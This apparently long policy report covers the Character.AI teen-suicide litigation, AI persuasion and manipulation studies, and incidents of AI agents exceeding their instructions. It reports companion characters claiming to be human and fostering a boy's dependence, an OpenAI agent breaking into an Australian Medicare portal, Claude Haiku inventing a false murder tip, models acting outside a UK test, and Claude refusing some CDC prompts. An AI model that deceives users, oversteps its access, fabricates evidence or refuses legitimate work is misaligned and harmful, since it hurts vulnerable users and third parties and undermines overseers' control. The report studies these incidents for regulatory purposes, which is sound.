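Setzer began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. He withdrew to his bedroom, left his school basketball team and started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters and felt he had fallen in love with it. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his problems. He died in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with that character.

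His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle lawsuits over teen suicides (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement covered five cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case by a state.

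By then the company had barred users under 18 in the United States from open-ended chats. It told reporters that this went "much further than the law requires", as quoted by LegalReader. Kentucky alleged that the service still had no meaningful way to verify age, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*. If so, a child could get around the ban by giving a false date of birth.

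Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

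Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. The company said it would keep operating while it tried to sell the business, according to CBS News.

### One set of facts, several legal claims

Garcia's lawyers fitted the same ten months of conversations into several kinds of claim:

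| Claim | Conduct at issue | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | No age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, characters with human mannerisms | Could proceed |
| Negligence | Releasing an app with foreseeable dangers | Could proceed |
| Deceptive trade practice | Characters that insisted they were real people or posed as therapists | Could proceed |
| Breach of a child exploitation law | Sexual conversations with a boy under 16 | Could proceed |
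| Unjust enrichment | Taking his subscription fees and personal data | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The company's conduct as a whole | Dismissed |

Kentucky's attorney general sued an AI chatbot company under the state's consumer protection act and a data privacy law that had taken effect eight days earlier, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. The state alleged in its complaint that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", as quoted in Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

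Product law was an awkward fit because courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. The Florida judge allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, not anything the characters expressed. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but a character's remark about suicide is closer to expression, and manipulation works mostly through words. The judge addressed this by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Almost any harmful conversation could be traced to some design choice this way, so the distinction between design and expression may not hold in later cases.

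The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed the underlying model and computing services. The EU code had argued that harm to rights shows up mainly in finished products. Under the Florida ruling, a company that supplies the model could share responsibility for the product.

The emotional distress claim was the closest to an accusation that the company had abused a boy's mind. It failed because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and because the conduct was not directed at Garcia, who was not present. None of the claims was for a breach of autonomy, the freedom to make up one's own mind. The 2024 White House memo listed human autonomy among rights, but only for federal agencies' own AI.

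The action therefore came from courts and consumer protection officials. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, had also ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children.

### Four meanings of manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. A rational persuader offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, while a manipulator gets around the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers count manipulation as a harm even if it fails, because it disregards the person's right to deliberate. They call this "process harm" and use "outcome harm" for cases where the person ends up believing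 or doing something against their own interests.

In public debate, "manipulation" covers at least four things, and not all of them meet that definition. One is persuasion at scale, where one system argues with millions of people. The arguments could all be honest, in which case the concern would be who controls the system. Another is deception, which means causing false beliefs, as when a character insists that it is human.

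A chatbot can exploit a weakness or foster dependence without lying. For example, it may state the terms of a loan accurately while offering it to someone who has just described a gambling problem. Similarly, a person can know that a companion chatbot is software and still be unable to give it up.

Garcia's complaint describes deception, the exploitation of a child's immaturity, and dependence. Researchers have measured persuasion best, but the complaint has almost nothing to do with persuasion at scale, because nobody was trying to change Setzer's opinion on any public question.

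### What the EU and California prohibit

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

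Under the Act, either a system's "objective" or its "effect" can count, so an authority would not always have to prove that a company meant to distort anyone's behavior. That matters for companion apps, whose makers may only want people to keep chatting. On the facts Garcia alleged, the clause on vulnerabilities would fit well, although an authority would still have to show that the app had distorted the boy's behavior and was likely to cause the harm.

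The harm requirement makes the ban harder to apply to mass persuasion. If a chatbot moved a million voters slightly toward one party, few of them would individually suffer significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. The EU code comes closer to addressing this, because the risk of harmful manipulation that it requires providers to assess includes effects on large populations. But this requirement applies only to the most capable models, and a companion app can run on a much smaller one.

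California's SB 243, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. An operator must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexual images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

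The statute is stronger on deception than on dependence. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. The suicide procedure also has limits. In his final messages, as the court quoted them, Setzer wrote about coming home to the character and did not mention death, so software that searches for explicit terms could have missed them.

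### How much a conversation can change an opinion

Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the largest experiments on AI persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

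The average persuasive setup moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. Tailoring arguments to information about each person added less than half a point. Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Combining the most effective methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

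Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% of the time when told to focus on information. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

This makes the results hard to classify. An argument full of factual claims looks like rational persuasion, but listeners can't properly evaluate it if they can't tell which claims are false. The evidence that they can't tell is fairly strong. In a second set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and the listener's sense that the other side had made things up (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

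The 2026 experiments compared AI with people in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, while elite debaters moved it by 8.3. The debaters, some of them world champions, had time to prepare and could win £1,000. Much of AI's advantage came from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

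Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In another of the experiments, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

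### What developers test

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation and published the first results alongside the model in November 2025. The fuller account by Akbulut and colleagues covers nine studies on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and had been told not to deceive. The rest read cards with one-sided information. Participants then made choices they believed involved real money, such as whether to invest a bonus or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

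In the policy conversations, another AI model found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% without those instructions. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to people's beliefs or choices on policy, although both versions of the chatbot were more effective than the cards on most measures. Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while those that maligned a group of people were associated with more.

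A regulator who counted manipulative tactics would therefore get different results from one who measured changes in behavior. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. A good result in one field is weak evidence about another. The measure of success also covers more than manipulation, since it counts everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by a fair argument.

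Neither DeepMind's studies nor the British ones tested companionship, which Akbulut and colleagues list among the settings researchers could still assess. They mention one benchmark, DarkBench, that tests models for tactics to keep users from leaving. It can show that a model tends to use these tactics, but not how they affect a person over time.

### Ten months of private conversation

Researchers can't estimate a chatbot's influence in a case like Setzer's by multiplying the effect of one chat in the persuasion experiments. The participants were adults who talked to a stranger, usually about a single assigned issue, whereas Setzer used the app for more than ten months and chose characters he cared about. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The fading they observed could mean that people recover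 quickly, or that the influence lasts only while the conversations continue, as they do with a companion chatbot.

The outcomes also differ in how easily they can be measured. Researchers can use a survey to measure whether someone agrees more with a housing policy, but they have no comparable scale for whether someone has stopped seeing friends. A person who is losing touch with friends may even report enjoying the conversations with the chatbot.

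Averages can also hide rare, severe harms. Suppose a companion app causes a severe crisis in one user in 20,000 each year. A year-long trial with 5,000 people would have a 78% chance of finding no cases. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the attorneys general, and at that rate more than 1,000 of them would have a crisis each year.

Observations of real users are also hard to interpret because people who are already lonely or depressed may seek out companion chatbots, so heavy users could be unhappier than others even if the app had no effect on them. Setzer's decline followed his first use of the app, but one case cannot rule out other causes.

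A company could get better evidence without assigning children to a product that might hurt them. It could give a randomly chosen half of its adult users an extra safeguard, such as a limit on late-night use, and compare the two groups after six months. But only the company can run such a trial, and it might discover that the safeguard reduces its income.

### Whether consumer law is enough

AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* argues from the Florida order that existing law is flexible enough for courts to manage without new doctrines. Attorneys quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* were less sure, describing a technology that "isn't squarely covered by existing law". The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like the Florida order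 may give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits could end up destroying the AI industry.

Consumer law handled deception well. Garcia had to show that a misleading practice had harmed her son, and the judge accepted her allegation that he believed the characters were real. Her complaint was weaker on the therapist character because she had not specifically alleged that he believed it was licensed. The claim depended on what her son had believed, which is difficult to establish after his death.

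This argument is limited because it depends on false belief. A companion app could display a permanent notice that its characters are software, which would satisfy part of SB 243 and remove much of the deception. A lonely teenager might still become just as attached to them. His family would then have to argue that the app was unfair rather than deceptive.

US federal law prohibits unfair practices. The regulator has to show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the injury is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A child's dependence on a chatbot could plausibly meet that test. For an adult who can cancel at any time, a company would reply that the injury was avoidable, and a court would have to decide how free a dependent person is to cancel. Because the families settled, no court reached that question in their cases.

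Consumer law is even harder to apply to political persuasion, because it covers trade and a chatbot that argues for a party may not be selling anything. Free speech protection is another obstacle. The Florida judge was "not prepared" to treat the characters' output as protected speech at that early stage, which left the issue open. A later court would probably protect a chatbot's argument about taxes more than a character's claim to a child that it was human.

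Consumer law was also slow. Kentucky sued almost two years after Setzer's death, and nine months later the company was bankrupt. The state asked for at least $2,000 per violation, and WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety* reported that thousands of Kentucky minors used the service. If a court counted one violation for each of 5,000 children, the minimum penalty would be $10 million, half of what Disney agreed to pay for its license. The state might collect very little because other creditors also have claims.

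Still, the company barred minors from open-ended chats before any court had found it liable, and Meta closed its AI chatbots to minors too, according to the same Bloomberg Government report. The threat of lawsuits probably contributed to both decisions. That threat is a reasonable way to deal with a danger that has already hurt identifiable people, but it gives companies little reason to look for harm that nobody has noticed yet, because any evidence they find of dependence among their users could help the next plaintiff.

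## Loss of control and the agent that breached an Australian health data portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had told it to. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice and another four to tell the Australian government. A privacy regulator would see a possible data breach, and a frontier safety researcher would see an agent acting beyond its instructions. Few laws would have required a report, because the agent injured nobody and seems to have taken no personal information.

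### Twelve weeks from breach to notice

OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

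Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had not reached any individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026).

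Accounts differ on whether the agent took login credentials. OpenAI wrote to the government on September 10 that it had found no evidence of this, but after the company later apologized, Stanciuc reported that the agent had taken some. OpenAI may have learned more in between. This matters because credentials can give access to other systems, which may hold more than statistics.

OpenAI's models also accessed three other Australian agencies' websites without permission that month. They retrieved system settings and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and survey totals from Victoria's health department. The material they downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

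| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the security flaw and alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
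| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| September 24 (Australian time) | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. It delayed reporting the breach because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the company and the Guardian. OpenAI eventually wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles earlier in September and, by Marles's account, did not mention the breach.

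Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded it had botched its handling of the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The government set up its own taskforce, ordered a rapid review and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

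### What each Australian body could investigate

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces the Privacy Act, could ask whether the agent had reached anyone's personal information and whether Services Australia had protected that information properly. Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office, so a weakness in one of its websites deserves attention even if that site publishes only totals. Totals can also identify someone if the group is small enough. For example, if only one patient in a town takes a rare drug, the town's total spending on that drug is the amount spent on that patient.

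The commissioner can require documents from an organization under investigation, which might include a log of the files the agent copied. But the investigation has to concern someone's privacy, and aggregated statistics normally reveal little about any individual. The Privacy Act also gives the commissioner no specific power to test an AI model. A log could show what the agent copied in June, but not how often it would do the same if OpenAI ran it again.

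A safety institute would start with that second question. It would also want to know why the agent kept looking for a way in after failing at the first agency, whether the safeguards on public models would have stopped it, and why OpenAI's monitoring missed it. Australia's AI Safety Institute has the right remit, but the government created it to study advanced AI and advise, without a law giving it power over developers. It also could not simply study a public OpenAI product, because the agent was an internal version. In its email, OpenAI offered Services Australia's security staff a briefing and "supporting evidence", but not access to the model.

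So neither body could examine the model unless OpenAI agreed. Before the breach, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that Services Australia also could not compel other organizations to share information about breaches involving credentials it had issued. The national auditor had recommended a new power to make them report, but only for incidents involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers. Even under that power, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach if the agent took only statistics and program files.

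The government's taskforce is asking whether the breach was illegal. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system gains access without authority. Australia's main computer offenses generally require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. An agent is not a legal person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. The taskforce could therefore conclude that the access was unauthorized but that nobody committed a crime.

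British testers had much better access to a different model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards turned off and internet access turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. Because the institute could repeat the exercise, it could measure how often this happened, and Australia lacks that kind of figure. But the exercise also exposed outsiders to a risk they had not accepted. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

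### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive model that had been on sale since 2025. Anthropic had set it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages had the tip form.

The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and placed the sighting near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

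The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 while checking its test logs, Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers."

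The tip could have done more damage than its vague wording suggests. A detective who already suspected someone might have thought "the description" fit that person. Police could then have questioned the suspect because of false evidence generated by a machine, and the suspect might never have learned its source. The tip alone would probably not have justified a search, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that an anonymous tip about a gun was not enough for a stop and frisk. It might have counted for more when combined with other weak evidence. It could also have helped a guilty defendant, whose lawyer could point to an unidentified witness the police had failed to trace.

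Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases of "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. It also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

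Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around restrictions that keep it from finishing a task. That describes the Medicare agent fairly well, but not the false tip. No restriction blocked the form, and the model seems to have invented a witness because its job was to invent a task. A better instruction might have prevented the false tip. The submission was still a control failure, because Anthropic did not intend it and could not correct it during the ten weeks when nobody knew about it.

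### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" combines rights and safety. It covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Australia's data breach scheme covers only breaches of personal information that are likely to cause someone serious harm. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by death, injury or catastrophe.

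| | EU serious incident | Australian notifiable data breach | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The AI system's provider or the model's developer | The organization that held the data | The frontier developer |
| To whom | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models | The privacy commissioner and the people affected | Office of Emergency Services |
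| How fast | Usually 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Medicare breach | Arguable, had it happened in the EU | No, if the agent took no personal information | No |
| False police tip | No | No | No |

The EU entry for the Medicare breach is uncertain because the Act and its code of practice do not fully match. The code, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. But the Act's definition lists harms, and copying statistics is hard to fit under any of them. OpenAI could also argue that the Act's research exemption covers a model still in training. If the five-day rule had applied, the report would have been due by August 17, more than three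 weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

California would not have required a report on the Medicare breach because nobody died or was injured and because nobody has alleged that the agent deceived OpenAI.

Australia's scheme puts the duty on the organization that loses the data. If the agent had copied patients' records, Services Australia would have had to assess the breach and warn the patients, but the scheme would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The 30 days for an assessment would have started only in September, when the agency had reason to suspect a breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

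If the folder had contained 10,000 named patients' prescriptions, Australia's scheme would probably have required Services Australia to notify those patients. In the EU, the same discovery could have made the event a breach of data protection law, reportable within 15 days. California would still have required nothing. The agent would have behaved the same way, so a safety researcher would have learned the same thing about it.

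The false tip would be reportable in the EU only if it led to something worse, such as an unlawful arrest. Otherwise it would be a near miss. All three definitions mostly require harm or likely harm. That suits an office that compensates or protects victims, but not researchers who want to learn from harmless escapes.

The EU definition at least connects the two kinds of office. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, an inspector who receives a report of a rights violation must pass it to the equality bodies and data protection authorities that Article 77 covers. The Act has no equivalent requirement for reports about general-purpose models, which go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

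### Specialists and people with rights claims

One argument for leaving loss of control to frontier safety specialists is that the cause lies in the model. Services Australia can repair its portal, but the same model could still try another website. Finding out why an agent doesn't stop requires access to its training and logs, and the ability to run it repeatedly. Open Forum's *Running amok*, an Australian commentary on an earlier incident, describes an AI acting autonomously as a problem of misalignment, where systems do things that people never wanted, and distinguishes it from criminals using AI to attack. The EU code similarly makes loss of control one of its four compulsory risks.

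Specialists also have reason to worry that other offices would rank these cases by the damage done. ANAO cites a total of 1,113 data breaches across Australian business and government in 2024. A privacy office with that many to handle would sensibly give low priority to a breach involving no personal data. Marles was right that the damage was minor, but an agent that breaks into a health agency for a figure on skin medicines might do the same at a hospital or a power company.

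The opposing argument is that the first people harmed by uncontrolled agents will have ordinary rights claims. Agents work through websites, forms, accounts and databases, so their failures are likely to result in a leaked medical file, a false statement to the police or a benefit record that someone can no longer correct. The people affected need to be told and to have the record fixed, and some will need compensation. A safety institute provides none of this, but a privacy commissioner or a court can provide at least some of it and can compel a company to answer.

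There is little evidence for this prediction so far. Nobody has identified a person whose rights the Medicare agent or the false tip violated, and not all the effects of the British tests on people and organizations amount to rights claims. The known cases also come largely from developers' own logs of agents on the open internet, so they may overrepresent mishaps with websites. Still, Haiku 4.5, a small model, needed no unusual ability to put false evidence in a police database, which counts against treating control as a matter only for the most capable models.

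The two arguments concern different jobs, since specialists are better placed to find out why an agent misbehaved and rights bodies are better placed to protect the people it affected. Neither can start until somebody discovers what happened and tells them, and reporting rules can shorten only the time between discovery and notification. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 55 of the 84 days to record the breach and the other 29 to send the email. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police.

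Services Australia would have learned of the breach by August 15 if developers had been required to notify a system's owner within three days of discovering that their agent had entered it without permission. This rule would apply whether or not the files contained names or anyone was hurt. But because the three days would start only when the developer discovered the breach, a company that rarely checked its logs would have little to report. The rule would therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor agents while they run.

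## Concentration of power and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Medicare agent did something nobody at OpenAI wanted. AI can also be dangerous when it does exactly what its operators want, if they use it to gain power that nobody else can check. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over two such uses. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The government insisted that any lawful use was its decision and blacklisted the company.

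### From a usage policy to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

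In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as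 essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed a formal designation on March 3, using a law that Congress had passed to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

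### One rights limit and one safety limit

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Amodei objected that mass surveillance threatens "our fundamental liberties". US agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for everyone at once.

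He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defense, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The two reasons overlap a little. In his emails to Michael, Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But a model that made far fewer mistakes would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, while making mass surveillance more effective and so more threatening.

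The government's main argument was that a software company should not decide how the military operates, because voters can remove a president but not the company's head. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government also worried that a commander under attack would have little time to wait for the company's answer. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit.

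According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon had also said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, and the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". For example, a missile defense system may have to choose and hit a target faster than a person can approve the shot. Such a system would seem to fit Amodei's definition of full autonomy, in which a machine selects and engages targets with no human in the loop, but a Pentagon official could regard it as ordinary self-defense.

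### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not shown that the company was likely to sabotage anything. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But the company had no access to the model once it was running on Pentagon systems, and the government later shifted its argument to the danger of a "poisoned" update.

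The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, in a 2–1 decision. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. At oral argument in May, a judge in the majority had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

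The majority's concern is partly reasonable. Anthropic can't intervene in a deployed model, but the model keeps any habits of refusal it learned in training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But every developer's model has habits from training, so this doesn't explain why only Anthropic would be a risk.

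| Measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked by Judge Lin, August 27 |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin, August 27 |
| Designation under the military procurement law | Struck down by Judge Lin, August 27 |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Upheld by the appeals court, September 25 |

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

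Meanwhile the Pentagon replaced Claude. By September 10 it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, about two months behind schedule because Claude was part of so many systems. One was Maven, an intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, who has a commercial interest in the matter, said the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

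### A contract in place of a regulator

No regulator took part in the dispute. The two limits were contract terms, which are a weak way to protect the public. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an official had broken the rule on surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

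The Pentagon could also buy from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A limit in one company's contract therefore restricts the government only if competitors insist on the same limit.

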